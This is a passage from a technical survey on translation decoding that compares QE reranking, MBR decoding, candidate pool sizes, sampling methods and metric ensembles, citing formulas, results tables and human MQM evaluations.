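Here $X$ contains the original source and its paraphrases, $K$ is the number of versions in $X$, and $u$ is a QE metric. With $K = 1$, this is ordinary QE reranking. Lyu and colleagues used 16 paraphrases, so $K = 17$.

A QE metric may be too sensitive to the wording of the source, so a candidate that scores well because of a quirk in that wording should lose some of its advantage when the source is paraphrased. In the paper's English-to-German test with an older translation model, as the number of source versions grew, the selected translations scored slightly worse against the original source but slightly better on the off-target metrics. Most of the benefit came from the first five paraphrases, and going from 17 versions to 33 added almost nothing.

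All three rules scored similarly with TowerInstruct-13B, a language model specialized for translation. Lyu and colleagues selected from pools of 128 candidates, using COMET for MBR decoding and CometKiwi for the other two rules. They evaluated the results with XCOMET, where higher is better, and MetricX, where lower is better.

| Rule | XCOMET, English to German | MetricX, English to German | XCOMET, Chinese to English | MetricX, Chinese to English |
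|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | 88.76 | 2.56 | 90.64 | 1.89 |
| MBR decoding | 89.19 | 2.46 | 90.39 | 1.90 |
| Source-based MBR | 89.47 | 2.44 | 90.70 | 1.87 |

Reranking had a clearer advantage with the older translation models in the study. For English to Russian, the MetricX error score was 4.27 for QE reranking and 5.17 for MBR decoding with a large training set, and 7.81 and 9.01 with a small one. Lyu and colleagues think MBR decoding caught up with reranking when the language model was used because that model produced better pseudo-references. This fits the formula above, in which MBR decoding does worse when $m$ is low.

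However, the study had no human raters, and its off-target metrics share training data with the metrics used for selection. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that source-based MBR may make exploitation worse by favoring "universal translations", which a QE metric scores highly whatever the source is. Averaging also can't correct an error that the metric makes on every version of the source, so if the QE metric doesn't penalize a missing "not", rewording the German instruction 16 times won't fix the score.

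How the rewordings are made also matters. Lyu and colleagues also tried making them by translating the source and then translating the result back in several ways. With the older models, this usually did worse than plain QE reranking. They suspect that the back-translations were too similar to one another. Another possible cause is that the back-translations were made from the model's own translation, so any error in it could carry over into the reworded sources and make the same error in a candidate look correct.

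With 128 candidates, QE reranking takes 128 metric calls, source-based MBR takes 2,176, and full MBR decoding takes 16,384. Source-based MBR also has to generate the paraphrases, and Lyu and colleagues found it much slower than QE reranking and than MBR decoding with a simple optimization.

### Documents and newer models

Both rules are less trustworthy on long texts. COMET models accept at most 512 tokens (word pieces) and the version of MetricX that Kovacs and colleagues used accepts 1,024, so part of a long document may go unscored. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested reranking on English and Japanese texts that averaged about four sentences. Its best learned metric split each document into windows of seven sentences, scored each with CometKiwi and averaged the scores. Choosing among 32 candidates this way raised BLEURT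 by 5.09 points overall, but by only 2.34 on documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens. BLEURT also has a 512-token limit, so its scores for the longest documents are unreliable.

In the same study, Mrozinski and colleagues reranked candidates on a flawed score. They prompted Gemma 3 27B to list the major and minor errors in each candidate and subtracted points for each error. A nonsensical translation marked with just one major error might then outscore a readable one marked with several. With ALMA, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, the COMET score of the selected documents fell from 72.88 with two candidates to 71.30 with 32, below the 72.62 without reranking. Adding a category for critical errors, weighted at 100, raised the 32-candidate score only to 71.88. When Gemma instead gave each candidate a single score from 0 to 100, the COMET score rose to 76.54.

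MBR decoding can fail to penalize omissions in document translation. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a method that matches the parts of a candidate document to the parts of each pseudo-reference instead of comparing the two texts as wholes. With 32 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, it beat ordinary MBR decoding on automatic metrics in English to German and English to Japanese. But Llama often produced a shorter summary of the English document in place of a Japanese translation. If most of the samples leave out the same passage, leaving it out barely lowers a candidate's score, even when the parts are matched carefully. A QE metric could detect the omission if the whole source fits within its input limit.

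Studies of newer models haven't settled which rule is better. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, ran both rules with three Qwen3 models and TowerPlus-2B on pools of up to 1,024 candidates. Their main analysis scored the translations with COMET. This favored MBR decoding, which also used COMET as its utility metric, over reranking, which used CometKiwi. They acknowledge this problem and ran a further analysis with XCOMET, but they aimed to predict which sentences benefit from more candidates rather than rank the two rules.

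### Which rule is safer

With a strong base model and only one metric available, it may be safest to use neither MBR decoding nor reranking, since no method using a single metric significantly beat greedy decoding in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation. The choice between the two matters more when the base model's ordinary output leaves clear room for improvement, or when a developer combines several metrics, for example by filtering with QE and then applying MBR decoding.

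MBR decoding is safer than reference-free reranking when the base model is usually right and its errors vary from sample to sample. The results for Malayalam suggest that it is also safer when nobody has checked the QE metric on the target language. It limits the damage from rare, severe errors but requires many more metric calls.

QE reranking is safer than MBR decoding when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples and the QE metric is known to penalize that mistake. This is most likely with a weak model in a language that the metric handles well, such as Lyu and colleagues' Russian models. The choice is harder for a weak model in a poorly supported language, because both the samples and the QE scores may be wrong. In Swahili, results were mixed, as raters found fewer errors with MetricX-QE than with MetricX, but more with AfriCOMET-QE than with AfriCOMET.

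A developer can learn which kind of mistake is more common by collecting sentences that the model mistranslates and counting how many samples in each pool share the error. If most samples share it, MBR decoding will probably keep it. The developer can then check whether the QE metric scores the correct samples higher. If it doesn't, reranking will fail on those sentences as well.

In all of the human comparisons, each selection rule used a different network, so the effect of the rule can't be separated from the effect of the metric. MetricX-25 works with or without a reference, so researchers could use the same network for both rules on the same candidate pools. Raters would need to compare the two selections directly, on whole documents as well as single segments. Repeating this with a weak and a strong base model would also test whether MBR decoding improves as its pseudo-references improve.

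## Setting the number of candidates and the sampling method

A larger candidate pool is more likely to contain an excellent translation, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the metric overrates. The size of the pool therefore controls how much exploitation a given metric and selection rule allow. The sampling method controls which kinds of bad translation get into the pool.

### How far selection moves away from the base model

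In best-of-$n$ selection, such as QE reranking, a system draws $n$ samples and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers usually measure how far this shifts the output distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected outputs.

Take an output that scores higher than a share $u$ of everything the model might produce. It wins only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

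$$
D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}
$$

With natural logarithms, this is about 0.64 for 4 candidates, 2.50 for 32 and 4.55 for 256. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* compares this with sampling until an output falls in some chosen set, where the divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Choosing among 4 candidates is comparable to restricting the model to about 1/2 of its usual output, choosing among 32 to about 1/12, and choosing among 256 to about 1/95.

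Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers give as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many samples one draws, but the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely turns up twice in a pool, which requires $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output to be far below 1. A short sentence with one obvious translation doesn't meet this condition even for small pools.

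The formula doesn't carry over exactly to MBR decoding either. It assumes a fixed ranking of outputs, but in MBR decoding a candidate's score depends on which pseudo-references the system drew, so the same translation can rank first in one pool but not in another. The formula's value is still an upper bound. A rule that picks from $n$ independent samples can return an output from a given set only if at least one sample falls in that set, and best-of-n already returns its top-scoring outputs as often as that limit allows. How far below the bound MBR decoding falls depends on the model and the sentence.

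Beirami and colleagues also show that, when scored by the utility metric, the winner beats a single random sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for 4 candidates, 97% for 32 and 99.6% for 256. Going from 32 to 256 candidates raises this limit very little but adds about 2 to the divergence.

### Two kinds of metric error

Whether the extra search does harm depends on the metric's errors. Suppose first, as in the earlier three-candidate example, that quality and error follow normal distributions with equal variance and that scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. At every pool size, half of the winner's lead then comes from error and half from better quality, so quality keeps rising as the pool grows.

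Suppose that 1% of candidates also contain a severe error like the one in the previous section, that the metric misses it, and that a candidate containing it always wins. The chance that the pool contains at least one such candidate is $1 - 0.99^n$. The last column of the table combines the two cases, assuming that a severe error puts a translation 15 points below the average ordinary candidate.

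| Candidates | Score gain, ordinary errors only | Quality gain, ordinary errors only | Chance of a severe error in the pool | Expected quality gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4% | +1.4 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8% | +1.5 |
| 32 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 28% | −1.1 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 92% | −13.4 |

The best pool size in this example is only six or seven candidates. With 32 candidates, the system's output is already worse on average than a typical sample, although most of its translations have improved.

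*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this rise and fall in true quality as common to a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. When all errors are normally distributed, however, true quality never peaks. The paper also introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the setting at which true quality is highest before it declines.

MBR decoding rarely selects such isolated errors, so a wider search does less harm there, unless the utility metric barely penalizes them.

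### Candidates and pseudo-references are separate settings

In MBR decoding, the same samples usually serve as candidates and pseudo-references, so enlarging the pool adds both. The extra candidates widen the search, while the extra pseudo-references only make each candidate's average score more precise.

If a candidate's score varies across pseudo-references with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average has a standard error of 5 points with 4 pseudo-references, 1.8 with 32 and 0.6 with 256. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the procedure's final choice approaches the best possible one at the same rate, $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of pseudo-references. With very few pseudo-references, a candidate can win because it happens to resemble the ones drawn, so adding more reduces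 this source of false gains.

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) drew 256 candidates per sentence from a small English-to-German model, M2M100, and varied only the number of pseudo-references used to score them (4, 32 or 256). The table shows the results for two of their five utility metrics. Higher scores are better throughout.

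| Utility metric | Pseudo-references | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no MBR decoding) | – | 75.1 | 53.8 | 74.1 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
| COMET | 4 | 82.3 | 56.5 | 78.4 | 50.2 | 21.9 |
| COMET | 32 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 50.9 | 22.4 |
| COMET | 256 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 22.7 |
| BLEURT | 4 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 49.1 | 20.5 |
| BLEURT | 32 | 77.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 50.2 | 21.6 |
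| BLEURT | 256 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 50.4 | 21.8 |

Increasing the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 32 raised every off-target metric, whichever metric the system was maximizing. Increasing it to 256 raised nearly all of them again, but by much less. Even at 256, BLEU stayed below the baseline with either utility metric. Soetedjo and colleagues address this remaining damage with a low-rank approximation that smooths the table of scores.

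They also write that a wider search worsens overfitting by giving the procedure more opportunities to exploit quirks of the metric. That is plausible for the reasons above, but this experiment can't show it, because it used 256 candidates throughout.

Eikema and Aziz varied the number of candidates separately, from 210 to 1,005, with 10 to 200 pseudo-references. Results generally improved as either number grew. Their utility metric was BEER, which is trained on human judgments but isn't a neural network. When they enlarged both sets together from 30 to 405, BLEU rose at about the same rate as BEER, and they saw no sign of overfitting. They used no human raters, and the result may not apply to COMET or BLEURT, which miss different errors.

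*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a neural metric. In English-to-Japanese translation with BLEURT as the utility metric, COMET rose steadily as the candidate pool grew, for both language models tested. But BLEURT and COMET probably share some errors, so this is weak evidence that people would have preferred the resulting translations.

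### Bias and diversity

More pseudo-references help only to the extent that their errors cancel. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, made this precise by splitting the error of the MBR score into two terms. Let $\hat{u}_i$ be the human rating of candidate $i$, $u_{ij}$ its metric score against pseudo-reference $j$, and $\bar{u}_i$ the average of those scores. Then

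$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\hat{u}_i - \bar{u}_i)^2\big]}_{\text{error of the MBR score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\hat{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\bar{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}
$$

"Bias" here means the average squared error of the individual comparisons, and "diversity" means how much those comparisons differ from one another.

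Suppose people would rate a translation at 80, and four pseudo-references give it 70, 74, 86 and 90. The bias and the diversity are both 68, so the error is zero and the average is exactly 80. If the scores are 86, 88, 88 and 90 instead, the bias is almost the same, 66, but the diversity is only 2. The average is 88, with a squared error of 64. The second set of scores agree more closely with each other, but their average is much further from the human rating. This happens when the metric fails to detect some type of error or when most of the samples contain the same mistake.

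Bias and diversity can't be adjusted independently, since part of the same variation enters both. If the bias is near zero, the diversity must be too, and averaging has little left to correct. Unusual pseudo-references add diversity but usually also make the individual comparisons worse.

Kamigaito and colleagues tested this with 64 candidates and between 4 and 64 pseudo-references, drawn with five sampling methods. Unfiltered sampling usually had the highest bias, but its greater diversity sometimes made it the best method. The gains from more pseudo-references were small in translation. For English to German with unfiltered samples, COMET rose from 85.7 with 4 pseudo-references to 85.9 with 8, then stayed there up to 64. However, COMET was also the utility metric, and they estimated bias from COMET scores against human references rather than from human ratings. The formula also averages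 over all candidates, so it doesn't capture the additional error from picking the one with the highest score.

### Sampling methods

A translation model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Sampling methods differ in which tokens they allow.

- Ancestral sampling allows all of them and draws in proportion to the model's probabilities.
- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
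- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least $\epsilon$.

A temperature $\tau$ then raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values of $\tau$ above 1 make unlikely tokens more common.

Suppose the model in the Ulm example has written "Today's train to Ulm doesn't leave until" and gives "4" a probability of 0.70, "16" 0.15, "four" 0.08 and the wrong hour, "6", 0.015. The remaining 0.055 is spread evenly over 5,000 other tokens. Ancestral sampling writes "6" in 1.5% of samples, and top-k sampling with $k = 10$ still allows it. Nucleus sampling excludes it with $p = 0.9$ but includes it with $p = 0.95$. Epsilon sampling with $\epsilon = 0.02$ excludes both "6" and the 5,000 other tokens.

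The difference is much larger at a temperature of 2. Ancestral sampling would pick one of the 5,000 stray tokens about 91% of the time, while epsilon sampling would still choose among the three good ones, with probabilities of 56%, 26% and 19%. But epsilon sampling can't remove an error to which the model gives a high enough probability, so "6" would stay if its probability were 0.05.

Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) compared these methods in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*. They trained translation models with 581 million parameters, drew 1,024 samples per sentence and applied MBR decoding with BLEURT. Professional translators then rated the output under MQM. The table gives BLEURT scores for English to German (higher is better) and MQM error scores for all four language pairs (lower is better).

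| Sampling method | BLEURT, English–German | MQM, English–German | MQM, English–Chinese | MQM, German–English | MQM, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, temperature 1 | 78.6 | 1.04 | 3.61 | 1.07 | 3.02 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 79.0 | 1.13 | 3.97 | 1.31 | 3.12 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 79.1 | 1.15 | 4.10 | 1.38 | 3.29 |
| Ancestral, temperature 1 | 78.9 | 1.16 | 4.12 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| Nucleus 0.9, temperature 1.5 | 78.9 | 1.25 | 4.09 | 1.22 | 3.57 |
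| Epsilon 0.02, temperature 2 | 79.6 | 1.26 | 4.40 | 1.25 | 3.38 |
| Beam search, no MBR | 74.4 | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the fewest errors in every language pair. It did statistically significantly better than every other method, except top-k sampling with $k = 10$ for Chinese to English. Yet for English to German it had the lowest BLEURT score of the six MBR settings. A developer who chose the setting with the highest score on BLEURT, the utility metric, would have picked epsilon sampling at temperature 2, which had the worst human rating of the six.

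Freitag and colleagues attribute the result to the probability threshold. In the examples they examined, every major error that raters marked in other methods' output contained at least one token with a probability below 0.02. One German sentence describes a security service monitoring a curfew. Nucleus sampling produced a translation in which a guard watches "the premises", and top-k sampling produced one about "the area". The translation from epsilon sampling kept the curfew.

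Raters saw nucleus sampling only at a temperature of 1.5, so the temperature may explain part of its deficit. They also saw only outputs chosen from pools of 1,024 candidates. Lower temperatures scored better on BLEURT for small pools, but Freitag and colleagues left the human evaluation of smaller pools to future work. It is also unclear whether the threshold of 0.02 suits a large language model.

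Candidates and pseudo-references can come from different methods. Eikema and Aziz recommend ancestral sampling for pseudo-references because, unlike nucleus sampling and beam search, it gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's expected score under the model. For candidates, they found that nucleus sampling produced a higher proportion of good ones. However, the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the model's own distribution, which includes improbable mistakes. Freitag and colleagues got their best human ratings by using epsilon sampling for both candidates and pseudo-references.

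Varying the prompt is another way to get different candidates from a language model without a high temperature. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024) gave the model different example translations for different samples. With 100 candidates per sentence, this raised COMET for English-to-Czech translation from 88.93 to 90.36. COMET was also the utility metric, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the metric. In the paper's text simplification tests, quality began to fall as the temperature approached 2, with one prompt or with many.

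### Larger pools with recent models

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* increased the pool from 1 to 1,024 candidates with five Qwen2.5 models and used CometKiwi to select a translation from each pool. For six well-resourced language pairs, scores on the neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

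Four bilingual raters scored the English-to-Japanese output from 0 to 100, on 50 segments per model. The average rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest (72 billion). The gains are substantial, but the starting point was a single random sample, which is usually worse than the greedy output that Kovacs and colleagues used as their baseline. The raters also saw only output from the smallest and largest numbers of candidates, so they could not have detected it if quality had peaked at 32 candidates and then fallen.

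For English to Icelandic, the neural metrics again rose steadily, but chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, the winning translation's CometKiwi score was 0.30 with one candidate, 0.36 with 16 and 0.41 with 256, by which point part of the text was Chinese. With 1,024 candidates, the score jumped to 0.80 and the winning translation was almost entirely in Chinese. This is the kind of rare, undetected error described in the worked example, and it appeared only in a very wide search.

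In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied how early a system can stop generating candidates. Their method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and tracks the best score so far. After a set number of batches, it stops if that score has varied by 0.001 or less. Otherwise, it starts another round, up to a limit of 512 candidates. Their main purpose was to save computation, but the results also bear on exploitation.

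The table compares reranking all 512 candidates with the fastest of QUIT's three main settings, which checks after every 32. GEMBA is a prompted language model, here Gemma 4, that marks errors in the style of MQM. Scores closer to zero are better. The data are from WMT24.

| Base model | Candidates | CometKiwi (utility metric) | chrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2, 30B | all 512 | 0.8366 | 47.67 | −2.37 |
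| Hy-MT2, 30B | early stop | 0.8290 | 48.77 | −2.03 |
| TranslateGemma, 12B | all 512 | 0.8376 | 43.59 | −3.12 |
| TranslateGemma, 12B | early stop | 0.8295 | 44.57 | −2.98 |
| Qwen3, 8B | all 512 | 0.8223 | 39.61 | −7.91 |
| Qwen3, 8B | early stop | 0.8067 | 40.72 | −8.10 |

For the two specialized translation models, the full search raised the utility metric but lowered both other metrics. This suggests that the later candidates were selected mainly because of errors in the utility metric. For Qwen3, which has no special training in translation, the full search slightly improved the GEMBA score. The pattern was less clear on the harder WMT25 data, where stopping early still improved the GEMBA score for Hy-MT2 but slightly worsened it for TranslateGemma.

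MBR decoding with COMET was far less sensitive to stopping early. With Hy-MT2 on WMT24, stopping early changed chrF++ from 49.86 to 49.85 and GEMBA from −1.79 to −1.78. MBR decoding selects a consensus translation, which later samples may do little to change. It also tended to stop later than reranking. Generating its candidates still took only about a quarter of the time needed for all 512, averaged over the three models and both test sets.

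Early stopping is only an indirect safeguard, because it depends on the same score that the search exploits. Generation continues when the best score has just risen, even if it rose because the metric overrated a candidate.

### Choosing the number with human ratings

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that best-of-n can be as good as any method at producing outputs that people prefer to the base model's, if the metric usually orders pairs of samples correctly and $n$ is well tuned. When $n$ is too large, best-of-n still exploits the metric, but a regularized version avoids this. Developers can't use the utility metric to tune $n$, because its score under best-of-n never falls as the pool grows. They can use human ratings instead, and need fewer of them than one might expect.

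1. Fix the metric, selection rule and sampling method. For each of several hundred held-out source texts, draw 256 candidates in random order and also produce the greedy translation.
2. Find the winner among the first 4 candidates, then the first 8, and so on up to 256. In QE reranking, each doubling changes the winner about half the time, so the seven pool sizes yield only about four different translations per source. For MBR decoding, use one separate, fixed set of pseudo-references so that only the number of candidates varies.
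3. Have one rater mark errors in all the different translations of a source, including the greedy one, without knowing which is which.
4. For each pool size, calculate the average MQM score and the share of translations with a severe error. Compare sizes on the same sources and resample the sources to get confidence intervals.
5. Choose the smallest pool whose ratings are about as good as the best. If no pool beats greedy decoding, don't use selection.
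6. Check the choice on fresh sources. The best of seven averages is itself a winner and probably owes something to luck.

If the raters can score every candidate in a pool of $N$, there is a more precise alternative. OpenAI notes that a single pool is enough to estimate the true quality that best-of-n would reach. Sort the candidates from the lowest metric score to the highest, and let $q_{(i)}$ be the human rating of the one in position $i$. For any $n$ up to $N$, the expected rating of the winner is

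$$
\hat{Q}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; q_{(i)}
$$

The fraction is the probability that candidate $i$ has the highest score in a random subset of size $n$. With 32 candidates for each of 50 sources, this takes 1,600 ratings and gives the whole curve from $n = 1$ to $n = 32$.

Neither procedure reliably detects very rare failures. If raters find no severe errors in 400 translations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Automatic counts on a much larger unrated set can help detect failures that a program can recognize, such as Chinese text in an Icelandic translation. The developer should also repeat the procedure after any change to the base model or metric, and for each language, because the best pool size for English to Japanese could work very badly for English to Icelandic.

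## Combining several metrics into one objective

A smaller candidate pool reduces the number of overrated translations that could be selected. Scoring every candidate with several metrics also makes each overrated translation less likely to be selected. If only one metric overrates a translation, the translation's combined score stays low. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, only metric ensembles beat greedy decoding. An ensemble helps more when its metrics' errors differ more.

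### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose $K$ metrics score a translation on the same scale. Each metric's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two metrics have correlation $c$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, divided by $K^2$:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{K s^2 + K(K-1)\,c\,s^2}{K^2} = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right)
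$$

With four metrics and $c = 0.5$, the variance is $0.625\,s^2$. If the errors were independent, it would be $0.25\,s^2$. Adding metrics shrinks only the second term, so with $c = 0.5$ the variance never falls below $0.5\,s^2$, which two independent metrics would already achieve.

The table applies this to an example from the previous section, in which a system picks the best of 32 candidates. Quality and error have equal variance, and one metric's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The last two columns split the winner's lead over the pool's average into the part due to quality and the part due to error.

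| Metrics averaged | Error variance | Lead due to quality | Lead due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $s^2$ | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Four, $c = 0.5$ | $0.625\,s^2$ | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Very many, $c = 0.5$ | $0.5\,s^2$ | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Four, $c = 0$ | $0.25\,s^2$ | 5.2 | 1.3 |

One can estimate $c$ from the correlation between two metrics' scores. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. Some of this correlation arises because both metrics respond to quality. If quality accounts for a share $\lambda$ of each metric's variance, and the errors are unrelated to quality, the scores should correlate at $\lambda + (1-\lambda)c$. A correlation of 0.75 then implies $c = 0.5$ if $\lambda = 0.5$, and $c = 0.6$ if $\lambda = 0.37$, which is roughly the value for COMET from the WMT26 results. These estimates combine figures from different datasets,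 so they give only an order of magnitude.

Shared training data raises $c$. Most learned metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, and if few of the rated translations contain a wrong number, none of these metrics is likely to learn how bad that error is. A shared pretrained network has a similar effect. If it represents "4 p.m." and "6 p.m." almost identically, every metric built on it will have trouble telling them apart.

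*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. Reward models are networks that predict how much people will like a language model's answers. In one kind of ensemble, the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, while in the other they also came from separate pretraining runs. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and those with separately pretrained members worked best. Neither eliminated exploitation, because all the members shared some errors.

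Translation metrics from the same family also resemble each other. When Kovacs and colleagues selected translations with MetricX-QE, the MetricX error score fell from 1.58 to 0.90, but selecting with COMET22 lowered it only to 1.40. Selecting with a metric from one family sometimes worsens the score from another. In Pombal and colleagues' English-to-Chinese test, MBR decoding with COMET lowered the BLEURT score from 72.9 to 72.6, and MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the COMET score from 87.2 to 87.1. In the other three language pairs, decoding with either metric raised the other's score.

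### Rules for combining scores

The German sentence about the Ulm train now has four candidate translations, scored by three invented metrics. Metrics 1 and 2 reward natural English and don't penalize the wrong hour in B. Metric 3 does penalize it, but its scores span only 5 points. The ranks run from 0 (best) to 3 (worst) and are listed in the order of the metrics.

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Ranks | Average rank | Median rank | Worst rank |
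|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train to Ulm departs today only at 4 p.m." | 80 | 70 | 62 | 2, 3, 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 3 |
| B: "Today's train to Ulm doesn't leave until 6 p.m." | 92 | 90 | 58 | 0, 0, 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 3 |
| C: "The Ulm train today leaves first at 4 p.m." | 76 | 74 | 61 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 3 |
| D: "The train to Ulm won't leave until 4 p.m. today." | 88 | 86 | 63 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

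**Averaging the raw scores** selects B, with 80 points to D's 79. Metric 3 has little influence because its scores are so close together.

**Averaging normalized scores** corrects this. For each metric, the system subtracts the mean of the four scores and divides by their standard deviation. D's normalized scores are 0.63, 0.73 and 1.07, which average 0.81. B's are 1.26, 1.21 and −1.60, which average 0.29, so D wins. But if all the candidates are about equally good on some metric, normalizing magnifies meaningless differences between them. Using a fixed mean and standard deviation from a separate dataset avoids that problem.

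**Average rank** does not require the metrics to share a scale. B's ranks average (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1.00 and D's average (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, so D wins again. However, ranks discard the distances between scores. If B had scored 5 instead of 58 on metric 3, it would still have rank 3 and the same average.

**Median rank** selects B, because two of the three metrics rank it first and the median is unaffected by how badly it did on the third. This protects against one faulty metric, but it also discards a correct warning when only one metric detects a real error.

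**Worst rank** compares candidates by their lowest placing on any metric and selects the best, here D. A low placing on one metric can therefore rule out a candidate, even if that metric is usually wrong. Ranking by the 75th percentile is milder and also selects D.

**Filtering followed by MBR decoding** uses a QE metric to keep the best few candidates, then MBR decoding with a reference-based metric to choose among them. The order of the metrics can change the result. If metric 3 filters the table down to two candidates, A and D remain, and either of the other metrics then picks D. If metric 1 filters first, B and D remain, and metric 2 picks B.

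An ensemble that uses ranks can include both reference-based and QE metrics. It can rank candidates by their MBR average for a reference-based metric and by their single score for a QE metric. To win, a candidate must then agree with the other samples and score well against the source.

Kovacs and colleagues compared the rank rules on 14 language pairs, using automatic scores. When they combined all 14 of their general-purpose metrics, selection by worst rank scored lower than selection by average rank on every one of those metrics. Median rank favored whichever type of metric was most numerous in the ensemble. In an ensemble of ten metrics that included four lexical ones, it raised chrF from 57.4 to 57.9 but worsened the MetricX error score from 1.09 to 1.28. In an ensemble without lexical metrics, it lowered chrF from 55.6 to 54.3 but improved MetricX from 0.99 to 0.94. Human raters saw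 only selections made by average rank or by filtering, so the other rules have no human evaluation.

### Human ratings of ensembles

The study's main ensemble, rankAvg:noNC, averaged each candidate's ranks under MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, CometKiwi22, BLEURT, YiSi (which compares the meanings of words) and four lexical metrics: chrF, chrF++, BLEU and TER (which counts the edits separating a candidate from a reference). For African and Indian languages, it added versions of COMET trained for those languages. A second ensemble, rankAvg:noNCnoLex, left out the lexical metrics and CometKiwi22.

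The table compares both with greedy decoding, two single metrics and two kinds of filtering. As before, the automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs and the MQM error scores come from six. The last three columns split the MQM total into accuracy errors, fluency errors, and errors of style, terminology or local convention.

| Selection method | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | chrF (higher is better) | MQM total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
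|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble with lexical metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble without lexical metrics | 0.97 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
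| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| QE filter, then MBR with an ensemble | 0.91 | 86.0 | 55.1 | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The three ensembles that mixed metric families reduced the human-rated error score by about 16% compared with greedy decoding (p < 0.001 for each). MetricX alone had reduced style and terminology errors but added accuracy errors. These ensembles reduced style and terminology errors slightly further and also made fewer accuracy errors than greedy decoding.

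Combining MetricX with MetricX-QE barely helped. Raters scored its selections 1.53, about the same as greedy decoding, and accuracy errors stayed near the level of MetricX alone. This fits the formula, because two metrics from one family probably have a high $c$. But this ensemble was also smaller than the others, so the study doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of ensemble size.

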